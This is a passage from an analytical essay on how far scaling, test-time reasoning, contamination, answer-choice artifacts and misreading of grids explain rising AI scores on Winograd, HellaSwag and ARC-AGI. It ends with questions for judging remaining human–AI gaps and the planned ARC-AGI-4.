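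If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for some tasks, such as cup tracking, no amount of extra width or training data will let a transformer of fixed depth answer correctly in one pass at every length. The theorems do not show that ARC-AGI-1 was one of these tasks. Models that answered directly could equally have scored low because pretraining on text had failed to teach them skills that fit within a single pass.

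## What else could have raised the scores

Crediting scale for the gains on commonsense suites and test-time reasoning for the gains on ARC assumes that scores rose because models got better at what the tests were meant to measure. Audits have found that models can also reach right answers by using clues in the answer choices or by practicing on similar puzzles. They have also found that models often failed ARC puzzles because they misread the grid, which would make the early scores a poor guide to how well models infer rules.

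### Winograd sentences scored in pairs

A model that always picks the trophy gets half of the trophy-and-suitcase pair right without understanding either sentence. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives credit only when a model gets both sentences right, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. It also tests models on sentences with so many words removed that nobody should be able to answer them. One version removes both nouns ("doesn't fit into because it is too large"), and another keeps only the clause with the pronoun ("because it is too large"). The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

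The table gives their results for RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande as in the 2019 result that defeated the Winograd challenge.

| Test | Version | Single sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| | Nouns removed | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| | Pronoun clause only | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | Full sentence | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| | Nouns removed | 53.1% | 31.1% |
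| | Pronoun clause only | 53.1% | 22.3% |

Scoring in pairs would lower human scores too, but by less. People who get 96.5% of single sentences right must get at least 93% of pairs right, so the gap between them and RoBERTa grows from about 7 points to at least about 14.

The damaged sentences cast more doubt on the 2019 result. After correction for chance, RoBERTa scored 79.4% on the full Winograd schemas and 29.8% when given only the clause containing the pronoun. Clues unrelated to the meaning of the sentence could therefore explain more than a third of its success. They could explain only about a seventh of its success on WinoGrande, so Sakaguchi and colleagues' filtering seems to have worked.

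Elazar and colleagues also argued that models had learned most of their apparent common sense from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They tested models without fine-tuning by having each one choose "large" or "small" to complete "the trophy is too ..." and then "the brown suitcase is too ...". The best model, ALBERT, got 58.7% of single WinoGrande sentences right but got both sentences right in only 20.8% of pairs, a performance the researchers called random.

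Those two numbers mean that ALBERT got both sentences right in 21% of pairs, exactly one right in 76%, and neither right in 3%. Getting exactly one right means choosing the same word both times, so ALBERT usually kept the same word whatever the noun was. When it did switch words, it was right about six times out of seven, much more often than chance. The much larger GPT-3 had already scored 77.7% on WinoGrande in 2020 without fine-tuning. If all those sentences came in pairs, it must have got at least 55% of the pairs right. Stricter scoring therefore weakens the claim that models had matched people by 2019, but most of the effect of pretraining scale on WinoGrande remains.

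### HellaSwag without the question

HellaSwag has more serious problems. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of two people. Gemini found language errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions and in the right endings of 24.1%. It judged at least one wrong ending utterly implausible in 85.1% of questions. One ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. The original GPT model wrote the wrong endings. They fooled BERT in 2019, but newer models can often reject them for bad writing alone.

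Another 8% of HellaSwag questions had more than one good answer, and in 1.1% the official answer was not the best one. A solver that chose randomly between two good answers and missed the mislabelled questions would lose about five points. Scores above roughly 95% therefore mean very little, and the human score is 95.6%.

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the question and had models choose among the four endings alone. On average, 68% of predictions did not change. Their results for two sizes of Qwen 2.5 help show what this means for the effect of scale:

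| Model | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 84% | 62% |

The larger model scored 18 points higher than the smaller one with the question and 14 points higher without it, so over three-quarters of the gain from size remains even when the models can't see what they are supposed to continue. But the larger model also uses the question better. Of the items each model missed without the question text, the smaller model answered 40% correctly when the text was restored, and the larger model answered 63%.

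Scale still raised the HellaSwag scores, because models also learn to recognise badly written text during pretraining. But much of the improvement came from spotting machine-written endings, so scale closed less of the gap in common sense than the scores suggest.

In the same check on Gemma 3 12B, removing the question lowered its PIQA score from 86.4% to 77.1%, so most of its success there didn't depend on knowing the task. Its WinoGrande score fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is chance. Gemma had started only about 9 points above chance, but the drop agrees with the earlier finding that WinoGrande has few giveaways. The GPT-3 series' gain of 53 corrected points on WinoGrande is therefore the best evidence that pretraining scale helps with common sense.

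### Test questions in the training text

The original case for the Winograd schemas assumed that nobody had posted the answers on the web, but that assumption failed. Elazar and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text included some of the questions, so its score of 88.3% should be discounted somewhat. RoBERTa also got the trophy pair right in both damaged versions, probably because so many web pages discuss that example.

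Chizhov and colleagues doubt that leaked questions explain the HellaSwag results. Models often chose the same answer when the question was removed, even if that answer was wrong, and memorising the test would not produce consistent mistakes. This is good evidence that the wrong answers were not memorised, but weaker evidence about the right ones, because HellaSwag's correct endings come from existing texts, including WikiHow articles. A model trained on the web may have read the original article without seeing the test, and could then recognise the real ending without the question.

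WinoGrande is better protected because crowd workers wrote its sentences for the test and its designers did not publish the test set's answers. A model can't have memorised answers that were never public, although it can still learn helpful facts from anywhere on the web.

### What o3-preview had practised on

On ARC, the main worry is that training on similar puzzles raised the scores. OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set for ARC-AGI-1, or about 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, and entrants in the ARC Prize competitions train on the same puzzles. OpenAI staff said that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of the model's training data and that the final version had no extra fine-tuning for ARC. But when ARC Prize announced the result, it had not tested a version without this training, which would be the most useful comparison.

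The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a rough substitute, because OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC. It scored between 41% and 60.8%, depending on effort, compared with 75.7% and 87.5% for the two configurations of o3-preview. According to ARC Prize, the released o3 also used a different underlying model, accepted images, had less test-time computation available and was trained further for use in products. Its training data probably still included some ARC material from the web.

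The smallest gap between the two systems is 15 points, and it reflects all these differences. Direct training on 300 puzzles probably accounts for only part of that gap, unless one of the other changes helped the released model. The released o3 still scored 60.8%, more than 55 points above GPT-4o. Most of the jump on ARC-AGI-1 therefore didn't depend on direct training on ARC, although this comparison can't separate the effect of test-time reasoning from that of the rest of o3's training.

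This problem is less likely to distort comparisons between effort settings, such as the one in which o4-mini's score nearly tripled, because the model has had the same practice at every setting. Practice could still inflate the gain if the model learned from it how to reason about grids in particular. Longer reasoning would then help less on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

### Generated puzzles and colour names

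Three hundred puzzles is few by later standards. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize (2025) describes the winning NVARC system as driven by synthetic data. Small networks also need a lot of training data. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they train on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle.

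Anyone can easily produce such material. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) lists several programs that produce it, including one that generates new examples for all 400 public training puzzles.

Private test sets offer less protection when a model has practised on enough generated puzzles, because it may have met something close to every rule in the private set without seeing any of the set's puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* states that its designers believe this has happened with leading reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

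Chollet and colleagues infer that Gemini 3 Deep Think's training included plenty of ARC data, but their evidence is suggestive but weak. ARC Prize gives models each grid as digits and doesn't mention colours. While solving one puzzle, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those digits. It could have learned them from public code and pictures of ARC puzzles, so knowing them doesn't prove that it practised on large numbers of generated puzzles. Chollet and colleagues also can't tell how much the ARC data helped.

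Direct leaks of the test are a smaller concern. Testing a commercial model creates some risk of a leak, because the company's servers process ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles. But the best entry in the 2026 offline competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, so a system can score that high without internet access or a commercial model.

Heavy training on similar puzzles could explain why DeepSeek's cheap 2026 model scored 84% on ARC-AGI-1 at its lowest effort setting. If so, recent scores owe much to this training, and test-time reasoning contributed less than the 2024 results suggested. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish contamination from real improvement.

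### New puzzles and stricter questions

New puzzles can at least rule out memorised answers. Mondorf and colleagues generated 1,600 puzzles for 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, and reviewed them by hand. They tested open models with reasoning on:

| Model | Parameters | Correct grids |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 32.9% |
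| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 63.5% |

The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored three times as high as the much larger Qwen3 from the previous generation. These models had never seen the puzzles, so something in the newer training helped with unfamiliar rules. That could be better general reasoning or more practice on grids, which would help because the new puzzles use the usual ARC format.

Each of these puzzles has ten test inputs, and the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of puzzles. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have done so on only about 1%, so it seems to apply some rules reliably and others unreliably.

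*PotARCin* (2026) found a similar pattern in stronger models on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all at low effort, got 84% to 89% of output grids right. Five further tests of each puzzle's rule included defining it, generating an example and inverting it. The models passed all five on only 38% to 58% of puzzles.

Stricter standards would lower human scores as well. But people also seem to reach their answers differently from models, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The study asked models to state their rule along with each answer on ConceptARC, an earlier set of simple puzzles. With medium effort and text input, o3 scored 77%, compared with 73% for people. In a similar run where o3 could also use Python, about 27% of its correct answers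 came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people.

Some of these rules used the digits as numbers. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This worked on the demonstrations but failed on the test grid. Such a rule depends on the arbitrary choice of which digit stands for which colour, and a person looking at a coloured picture would not think of it. Beger and colleagues also found preliminary signs that models have overfitted to the usual digits on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

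### Misreading the grid

Text is an awkward format for a picture. The model receives a 30 by 30 grid as one long row of digits, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. An early study, *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, found that GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 very simple ARC puzzles, and linked its failures to difficulty identifying objects in a sequence.

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, published days after the o3-preview result, the researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar (writing as anokas) sorted the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 mostly struggled above 512 cells, while o3 coped with up to about 4,096. Human success did not depend on size. Most puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle that size suddenly solves many more of them, even if its ability to infer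 rules has barely improved.

Bober-Irizar then doubled every row and column in 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved, which leaves the rule almost unchanged. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some loss is normal on a repeat, since o1-mini had solved only 39 of 57 previously solved puzzles when he retested them at normal size, but a fall from 39 to 8 is much too large to be explained by retesting alone.

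The experiment shows that grid size matters, but not whether the model misread the input or made mistakes writing the output, which also had four times as many cells. Even with perfect understanding, a model that wrote each cell with 99.5% accuracy would get 61% of 100-cell grids entirely right, but only 13% of 400-cell grids.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning directly, using models that accept images:

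1. A model describes each picture in words, one at a time. It never sees two pictures together at this stage, so it can't compare them to find the rule.
2. A model then receives all the descriptions along with the original pictures, infers the rule and answers the test question.

Wang and colleagues compared this two-stage method with giving one model the whole puzzle at once. The two-stage method did much better on three sets of visual puzzles, including Mini-ARC, which uses 5 by 5 grids. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one did the reasoning, the pair did nearly as well as the strong model working alone. From the models' written reasoning, they attributed about 80% of failures to misperception.

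The researchers credit the whole improvement to better perception, but the first stage also gives the model more text to work from. Writing down what is in each picture is a form of test-time reasoning, so the extra steps may have helped too. The researchers also classify each failure by its earliest mistake, and the model has to read the demonstrations before it can infer the rule. If it misreads a demonstration, they count only a perception failure, even if it would also have missed the rule. These objections apply less to the result from mixing strong and weak models, because the weaker model did all the reasoning across pictures.

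Giving models images instead of text doesn't solve the problem. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that replacing text with images lowers ARC scores, and o3's score on ConceptARC fell from 77% to 6%. *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) compared nine ways of presenting the same grids and found that models placed single cells more precisely with structured text, while images preserved shapes. Using both worked best, although the study covered only five puzzles and mainly one model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also attributes failures on ARC-AGI-3 to raw digits, but its evidence is a single trial.

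Low ARC scores from single-pass models don't show that those models were unable to infer the rules. Test-time reasoning may have raised the scores partly by letting models count rows and recheck cells. If so, reasoning would still be a cause of the higher scores, but the scores would be weaker evidence of a new ability to form abstractions.

Reasoning doesn't fix every perception problem, though. When Beger and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from low to medium on ConceptARC, its score rose from 68% to 77% with text but stayed around 6% with images. When o3 could also use Python to analyse the images at medium effort, it scored 29%. In those runs, it stated the intended rule on 40% of the puzzles, so it sometimes understood a puzzle but still produced the wrong grid.

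## Which remaining gaps would scaling alone close

Clues in the answer choices, practice on similar puzzles and misread grids all affected scores on these tests, so the score history fits several explanations of why AI improved. These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if developers scaled up pretraining without changing later training, test-time reasoning or the harness.

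### Four explanations of the same history

François Chollet's explanation distinguishes reusing learned methods from combining them into new ones. In the o3-preview announcement, ARC Prize describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. A prompt retrieves a suitable program, and the model runs it on the input. This is enough for a task that resembles something in the store, but for an unfamiliar task the model also has to recombine stored pieces into a new program. ARC Prize argued that the GPT models couldn't do this and that o3 could, by searching through possible chains of thought, though it admitted that it was guessing about how o3 worked.

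This would explain why scale was enough for the commonsense suites but not for ARC-AGI-1. But the explanation is hard to test, because nobody measures how new a puzzle is separately from the score. If a single-pass model fails a puzzle, one can say the puzzle was new to it, and if it succeeds, one can say it had stored the rule during training. ARC Prize's predictions about particular tests are easier to check, and their record is mixed. ARC Prize correctly expected o3 to do badly on ARC-AGI-2. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that AI might need many more moves than people even in games it could finish. But GPT-6 Astra, with the provider adapter, used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline.

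Reasoning may also help only when a model has had enough pretraining. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined which other test scores best predict a model's score on GSM8K, a school maths test. Scores on general knowledge and programming were much better predictors when models wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly, but WinoGrande scores were not. Models that had learned more facts and code therefore seem to have gained more from reasoning, although the models also differed in other ways.

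In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 7,000 versions of language models. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of finished models exceed, which shows roughly what good later training can achieve. Models fresh from pretraining already scored close to this limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but far below it on hard competition maths, where later training added a lot. The maths limit also rose over time, but mainly for models with the most pretraining.

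For models with 13 billion parameters, their estimated limit on maths rose from 3% to 94% over the period. Even at a fixed parameter count, some of this rise could come from scale rather than training methods, because a small model can now have a lot of pretraining. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on as much text as Qwen3 takes about nine times as many operations to pretrain as GPT-3.

The small ARC networks are harder to reconcile with this explanation, since Vakde's transformer scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 with no general pretraining. Pretraining may make reasoning in language effective without being necessary for every way of solving a grid puzzle.

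A more modest explanation is that scores rise on whatever developers train for. The Decoder attributed high scores on the ARC tests to relentless optimisation. The best argument for this explanation is that scores have dropped with each new format. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test appeared in March 2026. The best system reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 eight months later.

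The optimisation can also happen outside the model. The Decoder reports that Poetiq reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, the first score above the average human tester's 60%. Poetiq said the model had received no special training, but the company had adjusted its own prompts and code. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower form of this problem in mathematics. If the questions from a 2025 competition had leaked into training data, models released after the competition should have done better on them than their scores on an older maths test predicted. Among 90 models, the difference was in that direction but too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.15). This makes a large leak of those questions unlikely, but it doesn't rule out heavy training on competition maths in general, which would raise both scores.

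The last explanation is that AI systems had lacked explicit symbolic models, meaning written rules and variables that a system can inspect, test and change. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), who has campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, considered Astra's shorthand notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games a vindication. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

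Marcus called the post very tentative and said the main unknown was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Astra's notes support this explanation less than they appear to. Astra did far better with the adapter, which also kept its hidden reasoning, than with its notes alone. The hidden reasoning may contain similar symbols, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. The results also don't show that anyone had to build in a symbolic component. A neural network may have learned to write rules and code, in which case more training of the usual kind could supply the missing part.

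The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict:

| Explanation | If developers scale up only pretraining | On an unfamiliar kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge and recombination | Single-pass scores rise on familiar tasks and stay low on new ones | Reasoning helps even if developers have never practised on the test |
| Pretraining makes reasoning pay | Reasoning adds more to a model's score as pretraining grows | Reasoning helps most on subjects that the training text covers well |
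| Developers' targets | Scores depend more on practice material than on size | Scores start low and rise once developers train for the test |
| Explicit symbolic models | Models stay unreliable unless they learn to build explicit rules | Systems do well where they can check their rules against results |

ARC-AGI-3 fits all of these to some extent, since scores started low, newer training raised them, and the best model reasoned at length and wrote down rules. A better experiment would test models of several sizes, with reasoning on and off, in a format no developer had prepared for.

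### Forecasting scores from scale

If scaling alone will close a gap, researchers should be able to forecast roughly when. According to Ruan and colleagues, Owen had earlier fitted curves relating public models' scores to their training computation. Owen combined models from different families, which is risky because some families get much more ability than others from the same computation.

Ruan and colleagues got around this by placing models on a shared scale based on standard tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A single combined score explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 pretrained models, and within each family it rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. For one family and one task, their forecast has the form

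accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−P)), where P = w × log₁₀(C) + b

C is the training computation, and w and b are constants fitted to the data. Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that barely moves at first, rises quickly in the middle and levels off near 100%.

The researchers fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The forecasts worked well even on tasks where other researchers had seen sudden jumps, such as unscrambling words. Forecasts they published in May 2024 also held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. This is good evidence that some apparent jumps are the steep part of a smooth curve.

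The same formula gives a rough forecast for ARC. If P rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, the LLaMA scores given earlier imply that a similar model would need to be about 600 times larger than the 65-billion-parameter one to solve half the puzzles, and about 400,000 times larger to solve 97%. These estimates are uncertain because the models solved so few puzzles. But the S-shaped curve predicts larger gains from scale than the per-token formula discussed earlier, and even on that curve the human score is out of practical reach for single-pass models of that kind.

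Later studies suggest that forecasting is useful but fragile. The 2025 study of 46 tasks by Lourie and colleagues showed how much a forecast depends on the text used to measure loss. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two text collections had the same relationship between loss and HellaSwag score. When they measured it on computer code instead, one collection looked clearly better, even though the models and their HellaSwag scores had not changed.

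Zhang and colleagues tested their limits on models released after those used to fit them. On four of six tests, the share of newer models under the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The exceptions were maths, where newer models beat the forecast, and to a lesser extent a test of following instructions. Across all six, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat limit that ignored computation, so accounting for computation improved the forecast, but by less than is often assumed.

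*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) fits accuracy directly to the training budget instead of forecasting an intermediate measure first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a network trained to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves.

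Even an error of two to four points can mean a large error in the scale needed to match people. On the few-shot WinoGrande line fitted earlier, a tenfold increase in size adds about nine points before correction for chance, so an error of 3.56 points changes the required size by a factor of about 2.5. All these methods also assume that the future resembles the past, so a new training method can make their forecasts too pessimistic, as happened with maths.

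### Trends that reverse

Larger models do worse on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) presents 11 datasets of such tasks, collected through a public contest. The proposed causes include repeating memorised text instead of following instructions, imitating bad patterns in the training data, solving an easier task than the one set, and learning the wrong lesson from correct examples.

van Duijn and colleagues explain one of the tasks, called hindsight neglect. The model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, took the bet and won. The bet lost $89.50 on average, so the right answer is no. But in every example in the prompt, good bets had won and bad bets had lost, so a model could learn to judge a bet by its outcome. A small model that learns nothing from the examples guesses, while a larger one learns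 the wrong rule and does worse than guessing.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Scores still fell with size on only four tasks. On six, including hindsight neglect, they fell and then rose again, and on the last they rose throughout. The researchers suggested, but didn't directly test, that middle-sized models can do the distracting task, while the largest ones can also ignore it. The recovery was partial, since on several tasks the largest model still scored no better than the smallest.

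Performance kept falling with scale on a task that asked for the first digit of "998+109" and told the model to treat the expression as text. The answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1107 and answers 1. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on this task. On the other three, performance still fell at first but recovered in larger models. Written reasoning also helped on most tasks, at least for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Scaling made these models better at arithmetic, but they also needed a clearer indication of what the user wanted.

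*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) suggests that such reversals still happen on individual questions. It found 115 problems on which larger models did worse, making up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, smaller Llama models scored 48% to 68%, while those with 70 billion parameters or more scored 41% to 54%. The paper calls the effect very large, but any big test will contain some questions that larger models miss by chance, and selecting those questions afterwards exaggerates the difference. Some of the 115 problems may also have wrong official answers, as some HellaSwag questions do. The pattern appears across four model families, which makes pure chance less likely, but testing the models on new, similar questions would be a better check.

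A rise or fall in a test score over part of the range of model sizes doesn't show whether scaling will eventually close the gap.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Test-time reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models something like "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when the distraction was Python code. In their reasoning traces, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details.

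The most dramatic result is harder to interpret. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers. The researchers sampled five answers per question without setting a reasoning budget and ranked them by length, so confusion may have caused both the errors and the extra length. When they told R1 how much to think, the same collapse did not appear. The Claude result is better evidence that extra reasoning caused mistakes, because Claude's accuracy also fell when the researchers set the budget.

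OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the distractions, but it had trouble when a trivial question looked like a famous paradox. It did better when more irrelevant material made the paradox harder to recognise. When predicting grades, some models started with sensible assumptions but came to rely on misleading features as they reasoned for longer. Giving them worked examples mostly fixed this.

Gema and colleagues also ran the older inverse-scaling tasks at different reasoning lengths and found that performance declined little as reasoning got longer. The mistakes that come with larger models therefore differ from those that come with longer reasoning, and a test can be vulnerable to only one kind.

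Training can change how a model uses extra reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, at first, an audio model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, and penalised overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. A drop in accuracy with longer reasoning may therefore reflect poor training in how to reason, so it doesn't show that the task is unsuited to reasoning.

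### Five questions to ask about a gap

The experiments on the older tests suggest five questions for any test that people still find easier than AI systems do.

| Question | What a yes suggests | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Does single-pass accuracy rise within a size series? | More pretraining would narrow the gap | GPT-3 on WinoGrande |
| Does reasoning help when the weights stay fixed? | The model has abilities that a quick answer doesn't use | o4-mini on ARC-AGI-1 |
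| Does repeated sampling ever find the answer? | The model can solve the problem but not reliably | GPT-4o writing programs for ARC |
| Does a new harness help? | Poor memory or missing tools hold the score down | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Does new training data help? | A model of the present size can learn the skill | RoBERTa on WinoGrande |

Only the first question is directly about scaling alone, and a yes doesn't mean scaling would close the gap, because the score must also rise fast enough to reach the human level at an affordable size. LLaMA's ARC scores, for example, rise with size, but far too slowly according to the forecast above.

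A negative answer to the first question is also hard to establish. Exact-match scoring can hide progress, and scores may fall with scale before they recover, as they did on the contest tasks. Testers should therefore give partial credit where they can and test as wide a range of model sizes as possible.

On tests with many possible answers, repeated sampling shows fairly clearly which gaps scaling alone would close. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 300 independent attempts will include a correct one about 95% of the time. If all 300 fail, more sampling is unlikely to help in practice. Multiple-choice tests need a different measure, because random guessing would almost certainly produce a correct answer within 300 attempts.

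The last two questions depend on what counts as a fair change. A new harness should work on games its designers have never seen. New training data is informative if the skill a model learns from it carries over to a different format. If a model improves only on near-copies of the test, it may not have gained the ability the test was meant to measure, even though its score rose.

Several changes can help close the same gap, in which case no single cause should get all the credit. A developer would choose the cheapest change. For example, if memory and more pretraining both help, adding memory is usually much cheaper than training a new model.

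### Three gaps from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is no longer an open test for models that can use a provider adapter, but a gap remains in the standard harness, where models can keep only their own written notes. According to Faisal, the best score in the standard harness was 81.2% in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the largest difference reported in those results, scoring 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

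Gemini gains 47.7 points from the harness with no change to its weights, so it doesn't need to be larger to play these games well. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the competition's paper prize, also worked on memory. Their system keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code. A larger or better-trained model might learn to take better notes, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have done compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, but training one would be an expensive way to provide the memory that people already have.

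The $700,000 grand prize for the offline version of ARC-AGI-3 is also unclaimed. The winning entry scored above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, though on different games, so the unclaimed prize doesn't show that ordinary people are still ahead.

A second gap is in how much data a system needs to learn from. The best recent model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, well below the average human tester. Vakde considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, and argues that ARC is still unsolved by that standard because the leading systems rely on language models, large amounts of generated data or human knowledge built into the design.

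Large-scale pretraining can't close this gap, because the gap is defined by a condition that rules out such pretraining. The useful experiment under that condition would be to train a larger network on the same puzzles and see whether its scores rise or it just memorises them. Generated puzzles might also help, but they bring in the knowledge of whoever wrote the generator. Human testers are good at learning a new puzzle from three examples, but comparing the network with them is a little unfair because they bring years of experience with objects and space.

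The third gap is in vision. In Liu and Lee's 2026 shell game, the video models tested could not reliably follow three identical cups. Written reasoning alone didn't fix this, but fine-tuning a model to record each object's position did, so a model of existing size could learn the task.

Better training data therefore looks like a more direct remedy for this gap than extra parameters. Training models of several sizes on the same video would show whether scale also helps. Testing the fine-tuned model on people in a crowd or cars in traffic would show whether it had learned to follow objects in general. Failure would support the view that scores rise mainly on the tasks developers train for.

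### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the test will target what ARC Prize calls the invention gap, with tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones. In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize had already mentioned open-ended innovation and self-improving AI as possible subjects for future tests.

ARC Prize cites AI proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and the forced Navier–Stokes equations as evidence that AI can work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. It thinks those proofs drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration. On this view, AI still lacks the ability to come up with the original idea or question. Others might reply that proving a famous open problem already takes plenty of invention.

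It is unclear whether a test of invention can still be easy for humans. Most people can't invent a new branch of mathematics, but they can make up a game for a bored child or find a use for a broken umbrella. If ARC-AGI-4 asks for small inventions like these, ARC Prize could try the tasks on members of the public, as it did with about 500 people for ARC-AGI-3. If it asks for ideas that would impress experts, ordinary people will score low too, and a low AI score will no longer show that machines lack an ability most people have.

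Scoring will also be harder, because an invention can be good in many ways, while a grid is either right or wrong. Someone also has to judge whether the invention is new, and an idea that seems original to a judge may be in the model's training data. Without a way to check this, a high score could come from stored knowledge, and the test would have the same problem as Chollet's explanation of the earlier ones.

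In December 2024, ARC Prize wrote that we will know general AI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. If ARC-AGI-4 is hard for ordinary people too, that could be because its designers are running out of easy tasks that AI fails, or because they now care more about invention than about what most people can do.
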